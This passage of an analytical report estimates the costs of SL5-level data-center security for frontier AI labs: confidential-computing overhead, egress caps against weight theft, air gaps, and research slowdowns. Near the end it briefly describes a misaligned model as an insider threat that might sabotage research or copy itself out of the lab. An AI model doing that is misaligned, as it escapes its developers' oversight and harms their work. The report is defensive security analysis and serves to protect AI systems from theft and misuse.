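| Eight B200s | MiniMax-M2.7, 229 billion, tuned | About 3%, but 14% for short answers | Asad and Grunseid |
| B300 server | Qwen3.5, 397 billion, tuned | 1–7.5% | Nvidia |
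| Eight B300s | Kimi K2.6, untuned | 30–57% | Verma and Drean |
| **Training in one server** | | | |
| Eight B200s | 41 billion, 16-bit arithmetic | 12% | Asad and Grunseid |
| Eight B200s | 41 billion, 8-bit arithmetic | 19% | Asad and Grunseid |
| Eight B200s | 43 billion, only part of the model active at a time | 10% | Asad and Grunseid |
| Eight H200s | Gemma 4, 31 billion, fine-tuning | 18% for all weights, 32% for a small added set | Verma and Drean |
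| Eight B300s | Llama 3.3, 70 billion, fine-tuning | 21% for all weights, 30% for a small added set | Verma and Drean |

### Inference on one accelerator

Software affects the overhead more than the chip does. The *EnclaveX* range is far above the 8% that Verma and Drean report for the same model on the same type of chip. *EnclaveX* used prompts of only 128 tokens and serving software from early 2025, which probably explains much of the difference. The *EnclaveX* range is converted from the delay between tokens, because the paper's stated throughput overhead of 35% to 63% doesn't fit its delay figures if it means a share of normal throughput.

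Asad and Grunseid removed nearly all of the loss by moving the copying of tokens to a separate worker, so the host could start the next step. Their headline comparison overstates the benefit of this fix, since the tuned model was nine times the size of the untuned one and a larger model hides more of the overhead anyway. But they also report that the fix cut the time per token from 8.68 to 5.63 milliseconds, matching the speed without protection, so most of the improvement looks real.

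A lab may still need more spare capacity than the average loss suggests. In tests by Wang and colleagues, the protected 30-billion-parameter model stopped gaining throughput at about 32 simultaneous requests, while the unprotected one kept improving until about 40. They suggest reserving 15% to 25% extra capacity as a starting point. Some optimizations also work less well under protection. Verma and Drean tested speculative decoding, in which software guesses several tokens ahead and checks them together. On a single Blackwell chip, it raised the overhead of protection from 21–26% to about 70%, because it requires more communication with the host.

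### Inference across several accelerators

A large model has to be split across chips, and the way engineers split it affects the loss from protection. When every layer runs on all the chips at once, the chips must combine their results after each layer. Asad and Grunseid measured a loss of about 3% with the MiniMax model split across eight B200s and 1.5% with four. Four chips delivered 94% of the throughput of eight, so the wider split wasted hardware even without protection.

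The loss also depends on the length of the prompt and the answer. The chips exchange the most data while processing the prompt, and much less for each token they generate. With prompts of about 1,000 tokens, the loss Asad and Grunseid measured fell from 14% for answers of 256 tokens to between 1% and 4% for answers of 2,048. As prompts grew from 4,000 to 32,000 tokens, the loss rose from 9% to 14.5% in a set-up that split the model's attention calculations between chips, but fell from 11% to 2% in another that ran a different model and kept those calculations whole on each chip.

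Nvidia claims in its headline that protected inference reaches up to 98% of normal performance. Its table shows losses of 1% to 7.5%, with a median of 3.5%. Nvidia sells the chips and so has an interest in reporting small losses, but its result is close to Asad and Grunseid's, and Verma and Drean also found a slowdown of around 1% with the best-tuned software. A loss in the low single digits therefore seems achievable for a lab that serves a stable model and puts in the engineering work. Losses can be much larger without that work, as Verma and Drean found with the Kimi model. They ran it on vLLM, a popular open-source program for running models, without adapting the software to confidential mode.

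### Distributed training

Hardening slows training more than it slows tuned inference, even though training steps can last many seconds and fixed delays should therefore be irrelevant. The accelerators exchange large amounts of data during every step, and the processor can't always overlap these transfers with other work.

Lee, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training*, worked out how much encryption one common method needs. Each accelerator holds a full copy of the model, trains on different data, and then averages its corrections with the others by passing them around a ring. If n accelerators do this k times per step, each of them has to carry out

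4k(n − 1)

encryption and authentication operations. For GPT-2-XL on four accelerators, with 142 rounds per step, that comes to 1,704. In Lee and colleagues' tests, protection made a GPT-2-XL step take 41.6 times as long, and the average across six models was 8.7 times. Combining the corrections into fewer, larger transfers cut the GPT-2-XL figure to about three times.

These slowdowns come from an emulation of Nvidia's protection. Nvidia had not released the drivers for protected training on several chips, so Lee and colleagues wrote their own encryption code. Tests on real hardware have since found losses of 10% to 32%. The formula is still useful because it shows why the number of exchanges matters as well as their total size.

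Asad and Grunseid's 8-bit result may be unreliable. 8-bit arithmetic should be faster than 16-bit, but their 8-bit run was slightly slower even without protection, so the set-up was probably poorly tuned. Their explanation for the larger loss still makes sense. When the arithmetic takes less time, communication takes up a larger share of the step. This matters because AI data centers are moving toward lower precision. Verma and Drean saw the same pattern when they trained only a small set of added weights, which left less calculation to hide the delays. A loss of 10% to 21% is a reasonable summary of the measurements for updating all of a model's weights within one server, though Verma and Drean ran each configuration only once.

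A frontier training run uses thousands of servers, and none of these benchmarks covers a run that large. Accelerators in different servers normally exchange data directly over the network, but Asad and Grunseid report that current confidential mode blocks this, so the data has to go through both hosts instead. Chrapek and colleagues cite a test in which transfers between protected single-H100 machines reached 3 gigabytes per second, compared with 40 without protection. If an unprotected run spent just 5% of each step waiting for such transfers, a slowdown on that scale would make the step 62% longer and cut throughput by 38%. This is only an illustration, and a lab that designs its own network could probably do much better, but the single-server figures could still be far too low.

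### Newer chips protect more, at a higher price

Blackwell loses more performance than Hopper in Verma and Drean's tests. For untuned software under heavy load, they suggest planning for a loss of about 14% on Hopper and 25% to 30% on Blackwell. Issuing an instruction under protection takes 3.5 times as long on Blackwell and twice as long on Hopper. Blackwell also encrypts the links between chips and no longer treats the switch that connects them as trusted. This improves security, but the switch can't add up the chips' results, so the chips have to do it themselves.

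Software has improved more than hardware so far. The first public benchmarks, in 2024, covered single Hopper chips and showed that transfers from host to accelerator were a major source of overhead. By mid-2026, engineers had found ways to avoid much of that overhead on Blackwell, but many of the fixes were not yet in the standard versions of the software.

A new connection standard called TDISP could remove the bounce buffer by letting the accelerator exchange encrypted data directly with the host's protected memory. It needs support from the processor, accelerator, network hardware and drivers, and *EnclaveX* notes that Nvidia did not yet support it. Nvidia says its next platform, Rubin, extends protection to a whole rack of chips, and *Confidential AI Solutions* promises "performance comparable to unencrypted models". Neither page gives measurements, and Nvidia made a similar promise for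 Blackwell.

### Monitoring, downtime and hidden timing

Other security measures also use computing power, but the evidence on how much is much weaker. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from the US standards agency NIST, discusses the conflict between performance and security. Operators need continuous records of who touched which data and model, and have to produce them "without degrading the massive computational throughput required for AI". Guo and Tomlinson think operators can balance the two by combining hardware protection with constant checks on every user, device and program. This is plausible as a design principle, but the draft doesn't estimate how much computing power these measures would use.

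Much of this logging can run on ordinary processors, but AI systems that read prompts and outputs for signs of an attack need accelerators. Epoch AI estimates that a one-gigawatt site costs $8.5 billion a year, so every 1% of capacity that a lab sets aside for monitoring would cost about $85 million a year.

Downtime costs a similar amount. If a lab takes each server offline for four hours a month to install security updates, it loses about 0.5% of its capacity, or $47 million a year at the same site. Labs already cope with interruptions. Guo and Tomlinson report that hardware fails daily and sometimes hourly in the largest data centers. Training software saves its progress and can sometimes repeat only the lost part of a step, and labs can use the same methods for planned updates. A suspected break-in is harder to handle because the lab may not know which machines are safe to restart. Shutting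 down the whole site for two weeks would lose nearly 4% of the year's capacity, or about $330 million. Both durations are assumptions, and nobody knows how often such an incident would happen.

Hardening can also waste computing power by making code harder to tune. Confidential mode disables some of Nvidia's precise timing and profiling tools, because their measurements could enable side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from signals such as timing. Engineers rely on those tools to find slow code. Asad and Grunseid found that software that automatically picks the fastest version of a calculation was using unusable timings until they gave it another clock. A lab could lose performance this way, and a benchmark comparing confidential and normal modes would miss the loss if both ran the same badly tuned code.

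Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, found that shared memory still exposed certain metadata, timing behavior and coordination signals. One way to hide timing is to slow the faster operations so that every operation takes equally long. None of the benchmarks includes such a defense, and it could add more overhead than the encryption does.

### What the loss is worth in dollars

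In Asad and Grunseid's training run of a 41-billion-parameter model, each step took 13.95 seconds without protection and 15.8 seconds with it, an increase of 13%. A lab would need 13% more computing capacity to finish the same training in the same time. For a one-gigawatt site that costs $8.5 billion a year, the extra capacity would cost about $1.1 billion a year.

The middle case for construction hardened 30% of the site, which lowers the annual cost of lost computing power to $340 million. That would be twice the cost of the extra building work, which totals $1.3 billion in that case, or about $170 million a year at Epoch's rates. For the same part of the site, the lost computing power would cost about $80 million a year with the 3% loss from tuned inference and about $680 million with the 21% loss from fine-tuning on B300s.

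All these totals are illustrations, because they apply a measurement from one server to a large part of a data center. They also depend on the lab being able to buy the extra capacity. If chips or electricity are scarce, the lab gets less done instead.

### The price of SL5 is still unmeasured

The benchmarks measure the computing overhead of the protection that Nvidia sells today, which falls short of the draft SL5 standard. Some of the test set-ups weren't fully secured by commercial standards. Wang and colleagues ran their tests without Secure Boot, which checks a machine's start-up software, and Asad and Grunseid did not test whether the protection holds. The figures also leave out the effects of egress caps and the rule that confines each enclave to a single site.

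Thiergart and colleagues describe two ways to stop attackers from combining permitted operations into a forbidden one. One is used in Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design that removes the host processor from the trusted part of the system and has the accelerator's firmware verify the sequence of tasks. Checking every task could add to the fixed delays that already dominate some workloads. The other is to allow only large, combined operations that the lab has verified in advance. This could save computing time because the host would send fewer instructions, but engineers would have to verify new operations whenever researchers needed one outside the approved set.

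## What do sealed networks and outbound data limits rule out?

While confidential computing only slows work down, an air gap and a cap on outbound data rule out some work entirely and force a lab to reorganize much of the rest. Throughput benchmarks don't measure this loss, but a lab can calculate a good part of it from the size of its model.

### How much text fits through the cap

The draft SL5 standard by Thiergart and colleagues leaves each lab to set a cap that makes theft of the weights "infeasible within acceptable time scales". The calculation is simple:

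Cap = size of the weights ÷ time the theft should take

Dean assumes weights of about 2 terabytes and counts them as secure if an attacker can't steal them in under two months. Stealing them in two months would take about 390 kilobytes per second, so the cap on outbound data has to be lower than that. A cap of about 63 kilobytes per second would stretch the theft to a year. That is a sensible target for a lab that replaces its best model about once a year, because the stolen model would be outdated by the time the thief had all of it.

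A token takes about four bytes as plain text, so this cap allows about 16,000 tokens per second. That is enough for about 2,900 people reading non-stop at 250 words a minute. A one-megabyte image would occupy the whole connection for 16 seconds.

Public AI services produce far more than the cap would allow. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in early 2024 that the company was generating about 100 billion words a day, or roughly 1.5 million tokens per second. The cap would let through about 1% of that, and OpenAI has grown a great deal since. The comparison is rough, because Altman's figure covers all of OpenAI's models and a lab would cap only the ones it most wants to protect. Running copies at many sites doesn't get around the limit, because a thief who had broken into ten sites could take a tenth of the file from each. The lab therefore has to keep the sites' combined output under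 the cap.

The cap scales with the size of the model:

| Size of the weights | Rate needed to steal them in two months | Cap that stretches the theft to a year | Plain text allowed under the one-year cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 terabytes | 39 KB per second | 6.3 KB per second | 1,600 tokens per second |
| 2 terabytes | 390 KB per second | 63 KB per second | 16,000 tokens per second |
| 10 terabytes | 1,900 KB per second | 320 KB per second | 79,000 tokens per second |

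Smaller models are cheaper to run but harder to protect with outbound data limits. In Dean's scenario, frontier models grow until early 2027 and then shrink as automated research makes them more efficient. If a lab kept the cap of 63 kilobytes per second after moving to a 0.2-terabyte model, a thief could copy the whole model in about five weeks.

Even the right-hand column may be too generous. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) found that a thief could shrink stolen weights by a factor of 16 or more, so a cap based on the full file size is too loose. Dividing the cap by 16 would leave about 1,000 tokens per second for a 2-terabyte model.

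However, the calculation assumes that the thief gets the entire connection. If monitoring limited a thief to a tenth of the traffic, the lab could raise the cap tenfold with the same protection. The draft requires traffic monitoring, but a lab that raises the cap because of its monitoring has less protection if the monitoring fails.

No workable cap on outbound data protects algorithmic insights. Dean counts the loss of one kilobyte of a lab's most important recent secrets as a successful theft, and a cap of 63 kilobytes per second would let that through in 16 milliseconds. Dean says stealing secrets takes around a million times less bandwidth than stealing weights, but the sizes given, one kilobyte for secrets and 2 terabytes for weights, differ by a factor of two billion.

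### Sending less data out

The draft's design saves bandwidth mainly by putting systems that need a lot of data inside the weight enclave. Suppose an interpretability researcher is studying a model with 100 layers, each of which produces 10,000 two-byte numbers for every token. A full record of the model's activity on one token would be 2 megabytes, and sending it out under the cap would take half a minute. To compare thousands of tokens, the researcher has to do the analysis inside the enclave and send out only the result.

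The draft also suggests combining results before they leave, extracting only the necessary information, and deleting the model's written reasoning. If nine out of ten tokens are reasoning, deleting them lets the lab do ten times as much work under the same cap. It also keeps the reasoning away from anyone who wants to train an imitation on it. But any system that checks the reasoning for signs of misbehavior then has to run inside the enclave, which gives the lab more software to test and sign.

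Another suggestion is to have the protected model send out only a high-level plan for an experiment, while a less capable model in the wider SL5 network writes and runs the code. A plan might be a page long, whereas the code and debugging could run to many thousands of tokens. This works only if the weaker model is good enough to carry out the plan. If it has to keep asking for help, the protected model's replies add to the outbound data and reduce the saving.

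A lab can also compress the text. Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026), in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, tested several methods; two of the five authors work at Anthropic. A language model predicts the next word, and predictable text needs fewer bits, so a model on each side of the boundary can act as a very good compressor. The model on the outside can be a weak one that the lab doesn't mind losing. The savings are larger still if the strong model first rewrites its answer more briefly. Applied to the 63-kilobyte cap, the ratios that Rinberg and colleagues report give these results:

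| Method | Compressed size as a share of the original | Original text represented | Share of OpenAI's early-2024 output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 100% | 16,000 tokens per second | 1% |
| Ordinary file compression (gzip) | 33% | 48,000 tokens per second | 3% |
| Compression with a language model | 7.3% | 217,000 tokens per second | 14% |
| Short rewrite, then compression with a language model | 3.4% | 466,000 tokens per second | 30% |

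The method in the last row is a large improvement, and Rinberg and colleagues found no drop in answer quality on a coding and a math benchmark. But it takes extra computing power, and users get a shorter answer than the model first wrote. A thief can also compress the weights, which cancels most of the improvement. With the cap divided by 16 to allow for compression, the last row falls to about 29,000 tokens per second, or 2% of OpenAI's early-2024 output.

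Rinberg and colleagues' most extreme method sends only ten bits per answer. A small model, Anthropic's Claude Haiku, drafts an answer and asks ten yes-or-no questions about it. The larger Claude Opus answers them, and Haiku revises its draft. Only Opus's replies have to cross the boundary, because an identical copy of Haiku inside the enclave can generate the same questions. The cap would then allow about 50,000 answers per second, enough for a mass service.

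Of the questions that Haiku had failed and a stronger model had solved, the method let Haiku answer only 23% to 72% correctly on easier benchmarks and 7% to 38% on harder ones. Much of this gain didn't come from Opus. When Haiku answered its own questions, it did equally well or better on three of the eight benchmarks, and Opus's help added at most about nine percentage points on the others. Ten bits therefore seem to be a poor substitute for access to the stronger model, at least with a questioner as weak as Haiku.

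### One site per enclave

Some training runs span several data centers. Often, each site trains its own copy of the model on different data and regularly exchanges model updates with the others. The draft's ban on network links between enclaves makes this very hard.

Sending the corrections out under the cap wouldn't work either. A full set of corrections is typically about as large as the weights, so one exchange would take about as long as stealing the model, or a year in the example above. Compressing the corrections would help, but a cap tight enough to stop the theft will generally stop this kind of training too.

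The remaining option is to carry encrypted drives between sites. A courier who delivers 2 terabytes a day moves an average of 23 megabytes per second, about 365 times the cap. That is enough capacity, but the delay is a problem because sites normally exchange corrections every few seconds or minutes. In the training run that Asad and Grunseid timed at about 14 seconds per step, a site would complete some 6,200 steps between daily deliveries, and the sites' copies of the model could drift apart.

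Thiergart and colleagues suggest that daily deliveries might work for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, but they call the idea speculative. Daily deliveries are more plausible for reinforcement learning than for ordinary training because much of the time goes to generating and scoring attempts, which each site can do alone. The sites would still work from weights a day or more out of date.

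At an assumed $50,000 per trip for vetted couriers, guards and transport, daily deliveries would cost about $18 million a year. Waiting for them could cost far more. If a one-gigawatt site trained for 24 hours and then stood idle for 12 while the drives traveled, it would lose a third of its capacity, worth about $2.8 billion a year. The site could keep training while it waited, but the corrections would then be older when they arrived. Each trip would also take valuable data outside the shielded building, giving attackers a new target.

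A lab with several sites can still run separate experiments at each one, or train at one and run finished models at the others. But it can no longer combine them for its largest training run. With three equal sites, that run would get a third of the chips and take about three times as long, unless the lab trained a smaller model.

The obvious alternative is one very large site, if the lab can get enough electricity there. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, argues that building in security from the start is simpler and cheaper than adding it later. A lab that expects to need SL5 therefore has a reason to decide where to do its largest runs before it builds its next few data centers. But the single-site rule is one of the parts of the draft most likely to change, because it depends on whether long-distance links can be secured, which is still an open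 question. Thiergart and colleagues say new evidence could change the requirements.

### RAND's design for running finished models

A finished model is easier to isolate, because running it doesn't require exchanging corrections between sites or constantly changing the code. RAND's SL5 design for secure inference data centers, published in August 2026, takes advantage of this.

The design divides the system into strictly separated parts, so that breaking into one doesn't give an attacker access to the rest. Data moves between them through data diodes, hardware links that physically carry data in only one direction. An optical diode, for example, has a transmitter at one end and only a receiver at the other. A working service has to receive requests and send answers, so it needs a separate path for each direction.

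Diodes make ordinary networking difficult. On the internet, the receiving computer confirms what has arrived, and the sender resends anything that was lost. A receiver can't send that confirmation back through a diode, so the system needs special communication rules. RAND wants these rules formally verified, along with other critical components. Formal verification is much easier for small, simple systems, which helps explain why RAND wants only the features the site strictly needs, from the overall concept down to the circuits.

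RAND acknowledges that limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access make the design unsuitable for general use. It recommends the sites for national security, emergency response and pilot projects.

In *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers*, Comer and Young (2026) arrived at such limits by starting with the losses that an AI data center has to prevent, then removing every step and feature it could do without. The result is a special-purpose site that is available only intermittently, with fixed software, no networking, few people on site and tight restrictions on what anyone can bring in. These choices closely match RAND's design, and Comer works at RAND. Comer and Young concluded that adding controls to a general-purpose data center has "limited upside".

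Comer and Young also say that security and usability can be balanced. That seems right for users who can wait, such as an analyst who submits a batch of documents in the evening and collects the results in the morning. It is much less convincing for a chatbot, or for an AI agent that needs hundreds of quick replies to finish one task.

Fixed software has drawbacks even for users who are willing to wait. Engineers have reduced the overhead of confidential computing mainly by changing the software, and a sealed site would get such improvements only when the lab installed a new approved version. The site would also have to wait for new models and for fixes to newly discovered flaws.

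Restrictions on what enters a site affect repairs, because any replacement chip could have been sabotaged. If 5% of a site's accelerators failed each year and nobody replaced them, the site would lose 14% of its capacity in three years. The 5% rate is an assumption, but a lab would have to either buy spare capacity at the start or inspect a steady supply of parts.

### Customers and the outside world

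The draft SL5 network has no publicly accessible systems, so outside customers can't use a model there no matter how loose the cap on outbound data is. Allowing public access wouldn't be enough to serve them, because the draft's screening of incoming data also applies to prompts. If a service received 100 million prompts a day and the screening flagged one in 1,000, 100,000 prompts a day would go into quarantine. The lab could have people review only a sample, but the customers who sent the other flagged prompts would still be waiting for an answer.

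The air gap also cuts the model off from the live internet, so an agent inside can't search the web and can get the latest version of a program only if someone brings in a screened copy. The cap on outbound data doesn't limit incoming data, so a lab can still import huge training sets, but the data inside will be only as recent as the last import.

A lab that wants to keep selling its best model therefore needs another copy outside the SL5 network, and a thief would probably target that copy. SL5 would then fully protect the weights only until the model's release. If the lab releases each model after three months, slowing theft to a year achieves little, so the lab could raise the cap for a 2-terabyte model to about 250 kilobytes per second, at which theft would take about three months. Delaying release would protect the model for longer, but the lost sales could easily exceed the cost of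 the secure building.

Thiergart and colleagues expect this trade-off to become easier. They argue that once a lab is close to automating its own research, using a model internally will be worth more than selling it. Such a lab could keep its strongest models in the enclaves and sell weaker ones from ordinary data centers. The argument is much weaker for a lab that still depends on selling its best model to pay for the next one.

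Internal research fits within the cap as long as people are the main readers. A thousand researchers reading non-stop would use about a third of the 16,000 tokens per second. AI agents would use more, because their instructions have to leave the enclave to reach the machines that run the experiments. If each agent sent out 20 tokens per second, the cap would support 800 agents in plain text, or about 11,000 with language-model compression. A lab with automated researchers could therefore reach the cap during internal research, the use the draft was written for.

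RAND's fixed-software sites would suit government work better than research. Government analysts are few, many already work in secure rooms, and some of their tasks can wait. A sealed site could also hold an emergency copy of a model the lab has decided not to use for now. Storage requires no outbound data, so the lab could set the limit to zero until it needed the model again.

Mass consumer services are the worst fit for sealed networks and outbound data limits, because they need instant answers, constant outside access and far more bandwidth than a tight cap allows. Products that change every week fit almost as badly, even with few users, because the lab would have to approve each new version before it could run.

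## How much slower would research go?

Research code changes even faster than a product with weekly updates. A researcher may alter a program dozens of times in a day, and under the draft SL5 standard many of those changes would need some kind of check. The resulting slowdown could well be the largest burden of SL5, but it is also the hardest to estimate, because nobody has published measurements from a hardened AI lab. The rules do show where the delays would arise, and simple arithmetic gives a rough estimate of their total.

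### One experiment in a hardened lab

Suppose a researcher wants to find out whether training a lab's strongest model on 100,000 new medical questions makes it more likely to express uncertainty when its answers are unreliable. In an ordinary lab, the researcher might download the questions in the morning, write a short program, debug it by running it, and get a first result from a small trial that evening.

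In a hardened lab, researchers would first wait for data to clear screening in the staging area. Thiergart and colleagues allow stricter screening for riskier material, such as training data and infrastructure code. If the screening wrongly flagged 100 questions in a set of 100,000 and a reviewer needed five minutes for each, the review would take a little over eight hours. A researcher in a hurry could drop the flagged questions and train on the rest.

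An experiment may depend on dozens of free software packages, some of them maintained by one person in their spare time, and it can't run while a package it needs is in quarantine. Lab engineers could write their own replacements, but flaws in new internal tools are likely to go unnoticed for longer because they have far fewer users than popular public ones.

The researcher's own program also needs testing and a cryptographic signature, because it trains the model and so has to run inside a weight enclave. The signing rule also covers the small compiled routines that perform individual calculations on an accelerator. A researcher might be able to change a setting under an existing approval, but would need a new approval to use a faster routine for a single step. The draft doesn't specify how long the testing should take. Automated tests could finish in minutes, while a careful human review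 meant to catch a state attacker's work could take days.

Bugs multiply this delay, because researchers can't code interactively in an enclave. If the program crashes there, the researcher has to fix it elsewhere and send the new version through testing and signing again. Five failed attempts add two and a half hours if each check takes half an hour, and a full working week if each takes a day. The researcher can catch most bugs earlier by trying the program on a less sensitive model, which the draft allows outside the enclaves. But some bugs appear only in the full-size model, and a smaller model may not show the behavior being studied.

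Then the researcher waits for the two people, one of them a weight custodian, who have to authorize the run. How long this takes depends mostly on how busy the approvers are. In the simplest queueing model, with one approver and requests that arrive at random, the average wait is

wait = average length of a check × share of time busy ÷ (1 − share of time busy)

If each check takes ten minutes, a request waits ten minutes on average when the approver is busy half the time, but 90 minutes when the approver is busy 90% of the time. A lab that wants fast approvals therefore has to pay some of its most thoroughly vetted people to be idle for much of the day. It also needs approvers at night, or a job that crashes at 2 a.m. and needs authorization to restart will leave its accelerators unused until morning. Under the draft, each lab decides which operations need two people, so one approval could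 perhaps cover a series of runs.

When a run ends, a page of scores can leave the enclave immediately, but the researcher has to use separately signed programs inside the enclave to analyze any detailed record of the model's activity. Unexpected results often raise questions that can't be answered with the existing programs, so new ones have to be tested and signed.

Finally, the researcher wants to discuss the result with a colleague. If the colleague works in another office, the ban on video calls prevents them from going through a graph together live, though they can presumably still exchange text over the protected network. Compartmentalization is a bigger obstacle, because the colleague may not be allowed to know about the experiment at all. In a lab of 200 researchers, 19,900 pairs could compare notes. If the lab divides them into ten sealed compartments of 20, only 1,900 pairs are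 left, less than a tenth. Most of the lost pairs would never have had anything useful to discuss, but a lab can't tell in advance which ones would. Two compartments might also run the same failed experiment without finding out.

Thiergart said in May 2025 that the extreme compartmentalization typical of secret US government programs "would incur prohibitive productivity costs" for AI labs. She gave no figure, but she has little reason to exaggerate the harm to productivity, since she leads an effort to make SL5 practical.

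### From delays to lost output

Not every part of a research cycle would slow down. Reading, thinking and working on small models could continue much as before. If s is the share of the cycle that security affects, and that part takes m times as long, the lab completes

1 / (1 + s(m − 1))

times as many cycles as before. For example, if a fifth of the cycle is security-sensitive and takes twice as long, a ten-day cycle becomes a 12-day cycle, and output falls by about 17%. The table shows the loss for other assumptions.

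| Share of the cycle that security affects | That part takes 1.5 times as long | Twice as long | Four times as long |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 9% | 17% | 38% |
| 50% | 20% | 33% | 60% |
| 80% | 29% | 44% | 71% |

These numbers are illustrative, but they show that keeping work out of the enclave can matter as much as speeding up the checks. If security affects 80% of a lab's research cycle and doubles the time that part takes, the lab loses 44% of its output. Halving the added time could reduce the loss to 29%, and moving most of the work out of the enclave, so that security affects only 20% of the cycle, could reduce it to 17%.

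The table probably overstates the loss for researchers who can do several things at once. Someone waiting for a signature can start a second experiment, as long as it doesn't depend on the result of the first. Some delays would also overlap with existing waits. If a team already has to wait two days for accelerators to become available, a one-day approval during that time adds no delay.

But the table also leaves out the effect on which ideas researchers try. When each attempt takes more effort, they will plan more carefully, which partly makes up for the delay, but they will also drop some of their more speculative ideas. The number of completed experiments might then fall only slightly, while the lab misses a discovery because the idea behind it seemed too unlikely to justify the paperwork.

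### Would safety research suffer more?

Strict security could plausibly slow safety research more than capabilities research. Much safety research consists of trying things on the strongest model available, such as new training methods or ways to get past a monitoring system. Researchers have few general theories for predicting how such a model behaves without using it, and strict security limits how many people can use it and what they can do with it. Someone looking for a more efficient architecture, by contrast, can often test ideas on small models first. Suppose security doubles the time taken by the steps it affects. If those steps make up 80% of a safety researcher's cycle and 20% of an architecture researcher's, the safety researcher loses 44% of their output and the architecture researcher loses 17%.

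The argument is based on how researchers work today. It includes no measurements, and the 80% and 20% are assumptions. Capability research also needs the strongest model at some point, because a method that works on a small model can fail on a large one. The real difference is therefore probably smaller than in this example.

The slowdown would also vary a great deal within safety research. Under the draft, systems in the wider SL5 network can send prompts to a model in an enclave and receive its answers. A team that searches for dangerous answers needs little more than that, so it could run its programs outside the enclave and avoid the signing process, though it would share the egress cap with everyone else. Fine-tuning and interpretability research could not be done this way, and neither could research on monitoring a model's written reasoning if the lab deletes the reasoning before answers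 leave the enclave.

Security would help safety researchers in one respect. Thiergart and colleagues count a misaligned model, one that pursues goals its developers didn't intend, as an insider threat because it might sabotage research or copy itself out of the lab. They write that the defenses against such a model largely overlap with the defenses against states, so a sealed lab would be a safer place to study one. But a lab that distrusts its newest model may not let researchers use it as an assistant, and that restriction will slow them more as models get better at research.

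### Evidence from software cost models

Software engineering offers the nearest thing to measured evidence. Planners there have long tried to estimate how much security adds to the cost of a project, often by extending a standard cost model called COCOMO II. Boehm and Colbert (2004), in *Costing the Development of Secure Systems*, describe its basic formula as

effort = A × size^E × (product of the effort multipliers)

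Effort is in person-months, A is a constant and E is an exponent based on five features of the project. The model also has 17 effort multipliers, and a multiplier of 1.25 means 25% more work. Modelers set the values by asking experts for estimates and then correcting those estimates with data from real projects.

For security, most models have not got past the first step. *The Impact of Software Security Practices on Development Effort* (Venson, 2019) compiles the published multipliers. The table shows four of the models, with COSECMO's added percentages converted to multipliers.

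| Model | Effort compared with a project without special security | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Security extension of COCOMO II | Up to 1.75 times | Expert estimates, not validated |
| Weapon systems | 1.87 times | Expert estimates and 73 data points, cross-validated |
| Secure operating systems | Up to 3–3.75 times | Expert estimates, with a case study |
| COSECMO | 1.2–1.8 times at the lowest raised level, 9–32 times at the highest | Expert estimates, not validated |

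The figure of 32 times is the most dramatic and probably the least reliable. COSECMO follows the seven assurance levels of the Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying product security, and the highest level requires formal verification of the design. From the third level up, the added effort at each level is 2.5 times that of the level below, apart from rounding. Real projects are unlikely to produce such a regular pattern, so the modelers seem to have reached the top figures by applying a rule of thumb repeatedly.

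The weapon-systems figure has the best support because it is based on actual projects as well as opinion. But it only compares ordinary security with high security, so it can't show how much more the strictest measures would slow work down.

Venson also surveyed members of a software security group on LinkedIn. The 110 who completed the survey spent a median of 20% of project effort on security in new development. If the other work stayed the same, that would multiply total effort by 1.25. The sample is small and made up of people interested in security, and probably few of them were defending against states.

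The only evidence for higher levels of security is expert opinion. *Secure Software Development Levels and Costs* (Boehm and Venson, 2020) asked practitioners to compare the effort required at the lowest and highest of five levels. Seventeen people took part in the first round and 14 in the second, after seeing a summary of the earlier answers. The median ratios were 1.5 for requirements and design, 1.4 for coding and tools, and 1.75 for testing and review. Multiplied together, they imply that the highest level takes 3.7 times as much effort as the lowest. Using averages instead of medians gives 10.3, which suggests that a few participants gave very high answers. Participants also expected security features to make the software larger, by a median of 68% at the highest level, which raises the median estimate to about six times as much effort.

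A frontier lab would start above the lowest level, where security practices are casual or absent. If each of the four steps up the scale multiplied effort by the same factor, going from the middle level to the top would take about 1.9 times the effort, not counting any growth in the software. That is close to the weapon-systems figure, but the match depends on the assumption of equal steps and may be a coincidence.

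These multipliers are an imperfect guide to an AI lab because they mostly describe the work of building a secure product. Clark (2017) separates the cost of a product's security requirements from the cost of managing a secure development process. An AI researcher often writes a program to answer one question and then throws it away. The program doesn't have to withstand attack for years, so much of the first cost disappears. But it still has to go through the lab's testing, signing and approval, which are part of the second. A rule that adds half a day to every program barely delays a weapon system that takes years to build, but it multiplies the time needed for a script that took an hour to write.

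Even so, the weapon-systems multiplier provides a rough check on the earlier arithmetic. If writing and testing code takes a third of a research cycle, and security makes that part take 1.87 times as long, output falls by about 22%. Waiting for data, approvals and permission to talk to colleagues would reduce output further. A loss of a fifth to a third therefore seems a reasonable guess for human researchers who do a moderate share of their work in the enclave, but a loss half or twice as large would not be surprising.

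*Challenges in Developing Secure Software* (2025) reports on interviews in the German software industry. Interviewees named cost as a challenge more often than any other, and several described the coordination, documentation, testing and validation that security adds as a considerable burden. They also said that cost can lead companies to reduce or postpone security work. AI researchers under pressure would be tempted to do the same, and if they found ways around a slow approval process, the lab would pay for the process without getting all of the protection.

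### Direct evidence is still missing

Studies of developers on classified or air-gapped networks would be more useful than cost models, but published measurements are hard to find. Military programmers work on such networks for years at a time, so the work is possible, but their experience doesn't show how much faster they would have been with an internet connection. An AI lab may slow down more because its researchers depend so heavily on outside software and computing power. Older secret research programs and the labs' own training pauses provide only indirect evidence about these daily delays.

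The SL5 Task Force intends to measure how much security slows research. Its page at MATS lists "air gap implementation & benchmarking researcher productivity" among the projects it is recruiting for, but no results appear to be public yet. Anthropic's prototype environments may eventually provide some figures too. The Institute for Security and Technology says only that reaching SL5 while maintaining productivity will take "unprecedented coordination" among labs, data-center companies and governments.

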